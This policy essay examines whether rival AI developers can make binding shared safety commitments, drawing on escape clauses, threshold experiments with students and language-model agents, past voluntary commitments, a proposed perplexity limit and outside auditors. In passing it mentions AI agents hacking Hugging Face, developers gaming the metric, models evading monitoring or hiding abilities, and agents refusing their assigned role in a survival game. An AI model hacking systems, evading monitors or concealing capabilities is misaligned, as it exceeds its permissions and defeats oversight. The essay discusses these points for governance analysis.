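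The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has gone ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

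Google's version 3.1, from April 2026, is looser about security. Google may accept its existing measures if they "match or exceed" those that protect comparable models. It can therefore comply by matching its rivals, whereas OpenAI has to keep stronger safeguards than the developer that cut its own.

A right to rewrite a policy can also work as an escape clause. Anthropic's May 2025 policy described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. When the company replaced that policy in February 2026, an employee argued in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A reader replied on another forum that the old policy had been presented as unconditional and could have stated such a condition directly.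 The reader has the better argument about drafting, because rivals and the public can't plan around a condition if they disagree about whether it exists.

### How escape clauses can unravel an agreement

Suppose all five developers are complying, although the benefit needs only four. Developer B's clause releases it when one rival stops complying, C's when two have stopped, D's when three have and E's when four have. If A breaks the agreement, B may leave. If B leaves, C may too, followed by D and then E. A's breach can therefore end the agreement without anyone else breaking a promise. If B's clause instead required two rivals to stop, the other four would keep complying and everyone would keep the benefit.

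A mistake can have the same effect. If each of the five has a 5% chance of being wrongly suspected of a breach, there is about a 23% chance of at least one false suspicion. An agreement that ended at the first suspicion would often collapse without any breach. If it ended only when fewer than four appeared to be complying, at least two would have to be falsely suspected, and the chance of that is about 2%.

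Clauses that let a developer lower its standards can undo an agreement more gradually. Suppose five developers block 99% of dangerous requests and one of them cuts back to 60%. Under a rule like OpenAI's, each of the others could consider dropping to 61%. OpenAI's limit on overall risk should discourage this, but each company could argue that attackers will use the weakest model anyway, so its own cut adds little danger. If the first developer later returned to 99%, it would gain little unless the others did too.

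Escape clauses can also help an agreement attract signatories and deter cheating. Few companies would sign if they might end up as the only one holding back, and a company is less likely to cheat if doing so would release the others. Suppose exactly four developers agree to a nine-month pause, the race gain of 9 builds up evenly, and the other three resume training as soon as they catch a cheat. A developer that cheats from the start gets 1 for each month it stays hidden, compared with 7 for complying, so it comes out ahead only if it stays hidden for more than seven months. The threat to resume is believable because the pause has no benefit with only three complying, which leaves them no reason to continue. The threat weakens near the end, when little of the pause is left to cancel.

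The safest design uses the same number for both conditions, so the duty starts when four developers comply and ends when fewer than four do. But in the company frameworks, each developer decides for itself what its rivals are doing. Anthropic has one internal check. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of its directors, must approve the risk report if the danger from competitors' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. That makes it harder for Anthropic to reach a judgment simply because it suits the company, but both bodies are part of its own governance, and its rivals have no say.

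### Who holds the deposit?

An agreement among developers with a small race gain can nearly enforce itself. In the example, when the race gain is below 7, a pivotal developer that trusts three others will comply without a deposit, and a minimum-participation clause can help bring the four together. With a larger race gain, the agreement needs either quick detection or a deposit, and either way someone has to establish that a breach occurred.

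Developers could put the money in an account controlled by a computer program that pays out automatically. But the program couldn't detect secret training. An auditor would have to enter the finding, and a company about to lose a large deposit would dispute it. The agreement would then need an arbitrator and a rule about who may bring a case, which is the question of standing that the deposit was meant to avoid.

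The deposit still makes enforcement easier because a neutral party already holds the money, but the developers have to trust whoever decides when to keep it. With deposits of 24, that person would control a total of 120, and wrongly keeping one deposit would cost an honest company eight times as much as the pause.

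## Whether groups reach a threshold without an enforcer

Deposits and arbitrators are worth paying for only if developers would otherwise fail to comply. Supporters of separate promises and self-enforcing agreements expect developers to coordinate once they all know how many must comply. Those who want a regulator, a rival or a trustee to enforce the commitment expect some developers to defect and others to do the same in response. Economists have tested both predictions in the laboratory, usually with students playing for small sums, and researchers have recently run similar games with AI language models.

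### When players know the threshold

Milinski and colleagues designed the best-known of these games in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six students each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they hadn't given; otherwise they risked losing it all.

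When the risk of loss was 90%, the players had good reason to contribute. A player who gave a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20, while one who gave nothing in a failing group would keep €4 on average. Yet only five of the ten groups reached the target. When the risk was 50%, the two choices were worth the same on average, and one group in ten succeeded. No group succeeded when the risk was 10%.

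That record is fairly typical. *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods* (Croson and Marks, 2000) reviewed earlier threshold experiments and put the usual success rate at around 40 to 60%. Groups succeeded more often when the benefit was large compared with what they had to contribute.

Groups of ten did much better in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2012). Each student could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to everyone in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each student lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. They then played once for real money.

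Eight of ten groups reached the threshold. Another ten groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten succeeded. Barrett had predicted that uncertainty about the harm would not prevent cooperation.

These 20 groups are the best evidence for relying on separate promises or on an agreement that enforces itself. Nobody could fine players who cheated, but cheating lost them money. If everyone else bought 15 chips, a player who bought none saved €6 but lost €15, plus the 75 cents their own chips would have earned.

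Proposals and pledges may explain part of the difference from Milinski's result. In a later experiment, 240 students played a version of Milinski's game. Five of ten groups succeeded without pledges and seven of ten with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication helped cooperative players keep going when their group fell behind but did not sway "genuine free riders".

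A known threshold can also fail to help. In *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009) added a minimum project size to a game in which free-riding always earned a player more. This should have turned the game into an assurance problem, but the players, who met only once, often failed to coordinate. Thresholds that the experimenters imposed were "ineffective at best and often counter-productive", with or without refunds. Letting the players vote on a threshold didn't significantly improve the outcome.

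### All-or-nothing choices and refunds

*Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) reports on 45 sessions with ten players each. Players received ten tokens per round, and most sessions lasted 25 rounds. In some sessions, players had to give all ten tokens or none, much as a developer either complies or doesn't. These groups needed 50 tokens to earn the reward for every player, so at least five of the ten had to give.

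| Reward to each player, in tokens | Successful rounds without a refund | Successful rounds with a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 of 50 | 4 of 25 |
| 20 | 5 of 39 | 8 of 25 |
| 30 | 3 of 50 | 10 of 25 |
| 40 | 16 of 50 | Not tested |
| 85 | 23 of 25 | Not tested |

The threshold model explains the no-refund results quite well. If ten players each decide independently whether to give, with the same probability, the chance that exactly four of the other nine give is at most 26%. Giving 10 tokens is worthwhile at those odds only if the reward is above about 38. Groups nearly always failed below that level and nearly always succeeded at 85, although only one session tested the highest reward.

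With a reward of 30, the cost was a third of the benefit, close to the 3 out of 10 in the five-developer example. These groups succeeded 6% of the time without a refund, so a clear threshold and a worthwhile benefit may not be enough. But developers have an advantage over these players, who couldn't talk to each other or agree on which five should give.

Refunds raised the success rate at the three lower rewards from about 6% to 29%. That supports the designers of self-enforcing agreements, but groups with a refund still failed most of the time. The sessions in which players could give any amount suggest why. With a threshold of 50 and a reward of only 7.5, two groups without a refund began by giving about 39 and 16 tokens per round and gave almost nothing by the end. A group with a refund gave between 45 and 50 on average throughout but reached the threshold in only seven of 25 rounds. Players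 kept trying to get away with giving slightly less than their share. The refund kept the others from giving up when this happened, but players were still tempted to give less.

When the threshold was only 25 tokens, refunds made no significant difference. They help most when the group needs a lot from its members and the reward is modest. A bonus can help more than a refund. In a more recent laboratory test, offering early contributors a bonus if the project failed led more projects to succeed.

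### When nobody knows the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment also included 20 groups whose threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips. None avoided the loss. Sixteen bought so few chips that they were certain to lose, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of losing. The groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average, about half as many as groups that knew the threshold.

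Once a group had bought at least 100 chips, each extra €1 chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the buyer, and every chip also paid 5 cents. The ten players together gained €2 from each extra chip, but the buyer gained only 20 cents, so no individual had a selfish reason to buy one.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then varied the range of possible thresholds to find out how much uncertainty groups could tolerate. Each row of the table covers ten groups of ten students.

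| Possible thresholds | What an extra €1 chip was worth to its buyer | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it was decisive | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

Groups succeeded only when a chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, six groups contributed too little to be certain of reaching it, but each still had at least a 30% chance. Widening the range by five chips at each end made every group fail. The results for a threshold of exactly 150 and for a range of 100 to 200 match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups.

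AI developers are probably on the wrong side of that line for many risks, because they don't know how many of them must comply to prevent a disaster and can't assign reliable probabilities to the possible answers. In another experiment, groups did especially badly when they didn't know the probabilities, although early signs that members were willing to contribute helped. For a few measures, such as filters against biological misuse, developers may know the threshold well enough to avoid this problem.

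According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups that face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups that face only gradual harm. But they rarely cooperate enough to prevent the disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded in 2014 that when uncertainty is large, "strategic enforcement mechanisms are needed", and gave the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions as an example. Their result therefore supports using penalties, which could come from a regulator or from terms in the agreement, rather than relying on separate promises.

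### Do non-binding pledges predict contributions?

Pledges predicted contributions well when players knew the threshold. In the 2012 experiment, 98% of these players contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200, about four in five players contributed less than they had pledged.

The players who broke their pledges had also promised slightly more. When the threshold was unknown, players pledged nearly 16 chips on average and contributed about 8. When it was known, on average they pledged between 14 and 15 and contributed at least 15. Players who didn't know the threshold said afterwards that they had made high proposals to encourage others to contribute.

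A pledge is therefore good evidence of what someone will do if keeping it is in their interest anyway, and it can still be useful then because it reassures the other players. If they would gain by breaking it, even a generous pledge is very weak evidence. Rivals should trust a developer's promise to protect its own model from theft more than an equally solemn promise to slow down.

A few people will also break a pledge that is in their interest to keep. Of the 200 players who knew the threshold, two contributed far less than they had pledged, and each caused their group to fail. Having one more participant than the agreement needs, such as a fifth developer when four are enough, would protect it against one such breach.

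### What happens when groups have an enforcer

In *Gunning for efficiency with third party enforcement in threshold public goods* (2015), Andreoni and Gee tested an enforcer that automatically fined the player who contributed least, just enough to make contributing less than the others a bad idea.

In one version, the fines removed the incentive to let the project fail but left the players to work out how to share the cost. This helped only a little, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. In the other version, the fines also steered everyone towards a particular way of sharing the cost. After a single round, every player contributed exactly what the scheme required.

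The experiment is strong evidence that enforcement works, but the enforcer had to settle what each player owed as well as threaten those who contributed too little. Suppose a benefit depends on at least four of five developers complying. If a regulator punishes them only when the benefit is lost, they can still argue over which one gets to free-ride. A rule that all five must comply would settle that argument. A contract could contain the same rule, so the experiment supports mutual enforcement as much as public enforcement. Either kind of enforcer would have to be able to measure contributions and collect fines.

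### Games between AI agents

Three recent papers put language models into games of this kind. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models available in early 2025. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work in teams, rewarding it for the team's results, and tested it at ten stages of training. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) used ten copies of one small model and varied how much each could see of the others' past choices.

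| Game | Threshold | Punishment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues: public goods, seven agents | None | Agents could join a group that allowed it | Average gift between 5.4 and 18.7 of 20 tokens, depending on the model |
| Zarov and colleagues: public goods | None | None | Gifts fell from 81% of the agents' tokens to 31%, then recovered to about half |
| Zarov and colleagues: public goods | None | Yes | Gifts of 94 to 97% at every stage |
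| Zarov and colleagues: stag hunt | 6 of 8 agents | None | Agents choosing to cooperate fell from 98% to 56% |
| Zarov and colleagues: crew short of air | 2 of 8 must leave | None | Enough left in 298 of 300 runs |
| Ilami and Heydari: public goods, ten agents | 800 tokens, which the agents didn't know | None | Groups did worst when every agent could see all the others |

Zarov and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of games with and without punishment, and their results favour enforcement. But their public goods game has no threshold, so players always gain by free-riding, and even supporters of self-enforcing agreements would expect cooperation to be difficult without punishment.

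Their stag hunt is closer to the dispute. Each agent could take a guaranteed reward or try for a larger one that required at least six of the eight to cooperate. Later versions of the model cooperated less. They were more likely to mention the safety of the guaranteed reward in their written reasoning, but no more likely to mention self-interest. After a failed hunt, agents often reasoned that they couldn't count on five others, which is how cooperation breaks down in an assurance problem.

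The crew game shows how a non-binding arrangement can work for a long time and then fail. Two of the eight agents had to leave, apparently to their deaths, so that the air would last for the rest. In the two runs that failed, the crew drew lots. Most of the agents drawn declined to go and nobody else volunteered, so the air ran out with six or seven still aboard.

Ilami and Heydari's results count against the hope that transparency will be enough. In their threshold game, agents who saw all of one another's individual choices earned a total of 2,793, which was 23% less than the 3,628 earned by agents who saw none. The agents tended to copy low contributions. But earnings didn't fall steadily as information increased, and groups with much but not all of the information did almost as well as those with none. Publishing developers' safety records could likewise discourage careful developers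 if it showed that most were doing little.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models built for step-by-step reasoning often cooperated less than other models. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens on average and joined the group that allowed punishment 28% of the time. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 and almost always joined that group. People gave 18.3 in the earlier experiment the game was based on. These models are now old, and the researchers tested two of them only once, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

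All these results apply more directly to AI agents than to the companies that build them. A language model in such a game has no shareholders and can't spend its tokens. Its behaviour depends on training, which cut one model's giving in the same game from 81% to 31%. Companies that let agents negotiate or carry out safety agreements for them will need to test those particular agents.

### How far the results carry over to companies

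Having only a few frontier developers should make a threshold easier to reach. Most of the human experiments used groups of six to ten strangers, while five companies can negotiate in detail over who will do what. They also deal with one another for years, though repetition doesn't always help. In Cadsby and Maynes's sessions, groups with high rewards often settled near the threshold over 25 rounds, while those with low rewards drifted towards giving nothing. Those players could also try again after a failure, which might not be possible after an AI disaster.

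The companies' stakes are billions of times larger than a student's €15, but the benefit and cost of complying are both larger, and their ratio matters more than their size. Developers may also disagree about that ratio. In Milinski's game everyone knew the risk, and no group reached the target when the risk was 10%. A company whose board thinks disaster unlikely may behave like those groups, even if its rivals think the risk is 90%.

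Unequal positions make agreement harder. In the experiment with 240 students, giving some players a better start reduced the number of successful groups from five in ten to two in ten. When players could make pledges, six of ten unequal groups succeeded, compared with seven of ten equal ones. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players received between €20 and €60, and the poorer ones contributed more relative to what they had. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate contributions by poorer players. A developer that has fallen behind can't be relied on to contribute disproportionately, because it may have the most to gain by racing.

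Executives also act on behalf of shareholders, whereas most of the students played for themselves. In one version of Milinski's game, players elected representatives to contribute for them and could vote them out afterwards. The players tended to elect selfish representatives. Fairer representatives made up most of the shortfall the selfish ones left, so groups could still do well, but the selfish representatives and their voters gained the most.

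The largest difference from AI development is that students who contributed nothing kept some money but won nothing extra from the others' restraint. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with a known threshold, a player whose contribution was needed to reach it lost €9.75 by buying no chips. If cheating had also brought a prize of more than €9.75, about 1.6 times the cost of complying, every player would have done better by cheating. The groups' high success rate is therefore no evidence that developers would keep a promise to slow down if a company could win a large market by breaking it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* did reward speed, and players who fell behind took more risks, but its races had only two players and no group threshold.

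The experimenters also counted every contribution correctly and, in the experiments with pledges, showed everyone the results. But a developer may be able to train a model in secret, and its rivals would then have to decide whether to keep their promises without knowing whether it had kept its own.

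## Whether AI developers keep shared commitments, and whether a breach can be proved

Before the White House accord, AI developers made two large sets of shared safety promises, one to President Biden in 2023 and another at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They kept some of these promises and missed a few deadlines that anyone could check. For many of the other promises, outsiders can't tell whether the developers kept them.

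### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the first set of shared commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple the following July. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight promises. The companies agreed to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, and publish reports on significant new models. They also agreed to help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, study AI's risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change.

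*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises and gave credit only for what they had disclosed publicly.

| What the score covers | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest scorer | 83% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the members of the Frontier Model Forum | At least 60% each |
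| Average of all 16 companies | Just over 50% |
| Apple, the lowest scorer | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17%, with 11 companies on zero |

A company that scored zero for protecting model weights may still have had excellent security and kept quiet about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. A high score doesn't prove compliance either, since a company can publish a good policy and ignore it. The study found that what companies had done to keep their promises remained "highly uncertain based on public information" more than two years after the first of them signed. It attributed this to vague wording and the lack of any mechanism for monitoring the companies or informing the public.

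Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful than the company's best existing model. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. To call this a breach, a critic would first have had to show that GPT-4.1 was more powerful overall than any model OpenAI already had.

### The 2024 Seoul commitments

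Sixteen organisations signed the second set, including Zhipu.ai of China and Mistral AI of France. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

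Most of the leading developers met that deadline. Wildeford reported from Paris, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had published frameworks and that Google DeepMind had updated an existing one. Other signatories missed the deadline. xAI had published a draft, which it said it would revise within three months. It missed that date and published the final version in August.

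*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. All scored poorly, between 8% and 35%. The scores measure the quality of the policies, not whether the companies follow them.

The best-known accusation of a breach concerns Google. The company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, described the model as experimental, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

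The report's release date was public, but Google and the parliamentarians could still disagree about whether it was late because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a model. The text asks for public transparency, except about sensitive commercial information, and for an explanation of how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing risks. The parliamentarians had a good argument that Google had ignored the purpose of the promise, but they would have found it much harder to persuade an arbitrator that Google had broken its terms.

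### What a claimant has to show

To prove a breach, a claimant needs a definite duty, an act or omission to measure against that duty, and access to the evidence. xAI's missed deadline met all three conditions, but nobody had the right to act on it. The complaint against Google failed because it lacked a definite duty. A complaint about the security of a company's model weights would usually fail because the claimant could not get the evidence.

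The 2023 promise to test models shows how better drafting could help with the first two. The table divides the promise into parts and gives a stricter version of each. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Wording in 2023 | What it leaves open | A version that a claimant could test |
|---|---|---|
| "major public releases of new models within scope" | Whether previews and weaker models count | Any model that people outside the company can use, including a preview |
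| "drawing on independent domain experts" | Who is independent, and how much they do | A tester that owns no shares in the company and gets less than 5% of its income from it spends 20 working days on the final version |
| "give significant attention to" biological risks | What the test measures | The tester measures how far the model helps novices with an agreed set of laboratory tasks |
| "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures" | When the company publishes, and what it may leave out | The company publishes the tester's name, dates and conclusions on the day of release, and marks every deletion |

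Under the stricter version, a company that released a model without the report would be in breach that day, whether or not the model was dangerous. But a company can comply with every precise rule and still hire a tester who misses problems.

Each company's duty should also concern its own conduct. Suppose developer C wants compensation for a safety benefit that the five-developer agreement failed to produce. Because the benefit depends on how many developers complied, C would have to show what all four rivals did. If C has a 60% chance of getting good enough evidence about any one rival, its chance of getting it about all four is 13%. If the agreement treats A's training run as a breach in itself, C needs evidence only about A.

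A promise that nobody can enforce may still matter in court, but only after an accident has hurt someone. Wildeford points out that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most developers run a particular test because they all promised to, a developer that skipped it could have trouble claiming that it took reasonable care.

### A shared limit on capability

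In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a shared promise that seems much easier to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for judging every company's progress by its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next, over a test text of N tokens:

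loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. With a loss of 0.8 the perplexity is about 2.2, so the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower scores. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. (Those figures are losses, since perplexity itself can't fall below 1.)

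Pachocki expects that when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, more transformative abilities will appear and the main methods of checking a model's behaviour will work less well. He therefore wants developers to commit to a common limit, which none would cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He gives the example of a successor to the current practice of reading models' written reasoning. Stanciuc reported that developers would also agree on ways to check one another's safety claims.

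Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same. But so far there is no duty that a developer could breach. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen if one didn't, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

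It is also unclear to whom developers would owe such a duty. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but described it as something labs could do "individually", each adopting the common limits for itself. On that reading, the limits would be parallel commitments, and OpenAI would have no claim against Anthropic if Anthropic crossed a limit.

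### Does perplexity measure the right thing?

Kaplan's first objection is that the loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. His figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news article *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), compare OpenAI's models on a combined capability score that Anthropic calculates.

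| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3's loss was roughly the same as GPT-4o's, although o3 scored 22 points higher. OpenAI's own data also support Kaplan. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came almost three years apart.

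Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on pretraining would slow progress. Among downloadable reasoning models, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models did overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the most advanced private models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure about, a limit that everybody obeyed could cut the pace of progress by about half at most. The real effect might be smaller, because developers that couldn't improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into reinforcement learning.

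Kaplan also raises that shift as an objection, because he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of producing models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

His remaining objection, that the measure is easy to game, matters most for proving a breach. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as useful, and so stay under the limit while giving up almost nothing. In the comments on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman thought perplexity would be easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier, but accepted that a developer could deliberately sabotage its score.

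The same post raised a simpler problem. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 80 on the same passage. The one that splits it into 100 tokens averages 0.80 per token, while the one that splits it into 130 averages 0.62 and so appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70. OpenAI staff replied, correctly, that this would be easy to adjust for. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give both models the same score.

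Anthropic has a commercial reason to dislike a measure that might restrict it first, but its evidence about OpenAI's models doesn't depend on its motives. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called perplexity "a natural metric to track". It would be useful for tracking, and a tester could make cheating harder by choosing secret text after training had finished. But if an agreement limited only perplexity, a developer could build a much more capable model without breaching it.

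### A disagreement about Anthropic's own threshold

Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures reflect the danger more directly, but they are harder to prove, as a recent disagreement about how much AI is speeding up research shows.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. METR saw a private version, in which the company was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

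In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, which is a higher standard than "plausible". Evaluators with the company's private data couldn't determine whether it had exceeded a threshold it had set for itself. A rival with only the public report would have had no reason to doubt that the number was safely below two.

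An agreement could reduce such disputes if the duty didn't depend on the true rate of progress. For example, it could require a developer to stop for 60 days once an evaluator's central estimate of that rate reached 1.8. The estimate might be wrong, but everyone would know whether it had reached 1.8 and whether the developer had stopped.

### Who can see inside a developer?

Three kinds of outsider now have access to developers' private information, or soon will. The accord's auditors should be in place by the end of December. METR has been working inside Anthropic since October, and in November OpenAI announced four groups of embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

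| | Auditors under the accord | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Each company chooses its own | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Whatever the company and auditor agree | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Findings go to a committee of the company's board | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | They publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
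| Redaction | No common rule | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

The accord offers the weakest assurance of the three. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or keep the biggest risks out of the audit. So two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argued that rules would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

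Both writers have a commercial interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI audits, and strict accreditation rules would keep out some of its competitors. Her criticism is still sound, because it rests on what the accord leaves out, which anyone can check. Her remedy deserves more suspicion. Accredited firms know how to examine a company's controls but may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, and Desai partly acknowledges this.

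METR's access to Anthropic is much better. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic also can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

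A developer can let an outside assessor publish its conclusions but redact the evidence for them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers when a finding depended on something they weren't allowed to see. That helps readers, but an arbitrator deciding a disputed claim would need the evidence itself.

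Anthropic's reason is fair, and it makes a promise especially hard for rivals to enforce. Records that prove how a company trained a model may also help a competitor learn how to train one, and the more a rival could learn from them, the stronger the case for withholding them.

### Who could obtain proof today?

Whether a breach can be proved depends on whether outsiders can see it. Anyone can notice a missing report, and a rival or a university can send test requests to a released model to check whether it has biological filters. Secret training is harder to prove, because a rival can't calculate the perplexity of a model that it can't run, and has no right to ask for the records. When OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", other companies had little evidence beyond its statement.

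Public authorities can best obtain evidence from inside a developer because they can demand documents. But they could use that power against a developer that crossed a shared limit only if the limit was also a legal duty.

Nonprofits and investors can obtain private documents, as Musk did from OpenAI, if their lawsuits reach discovery. They need a good enough case to get that far, which they may not have if the breach is well hidden. A developer's own board can ask for anything, but it has the least reason to publish what it finds.

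The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI may hold the best proof, but they cannot bring a claim. Developers could change this by agreeing that evaluators must give their unredacted findings to an arbitrator, who would keep them from the other companies. Anthropic's reason for its redactions would then no longer apply. Developers could also show one another their training records directly, but competition authorities are likely to take notice when rivals share secret plans and agree on how capable their products may become.

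## Whether competition law lets rival developers bind one another

Like a safety agreement, a price-fixing cartel gives each member a reason to cheat, because a member gains by secretly selling for less while the others keep to the agreed price. Successful cartels therefore define what each member must do, watch for cheating and punish it. A shared pause needs the same rules, monitoring and penalties. It also resembles a cartel in substance, because competitors would be agreeing on what they won't build or sell.

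Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defection would make a pause more likely to work, but would also prove that an agreement existed and show its terms. A contract precise enough for an arbitrator to apply would therefore also be an antitrust plaintiff's best evidence.

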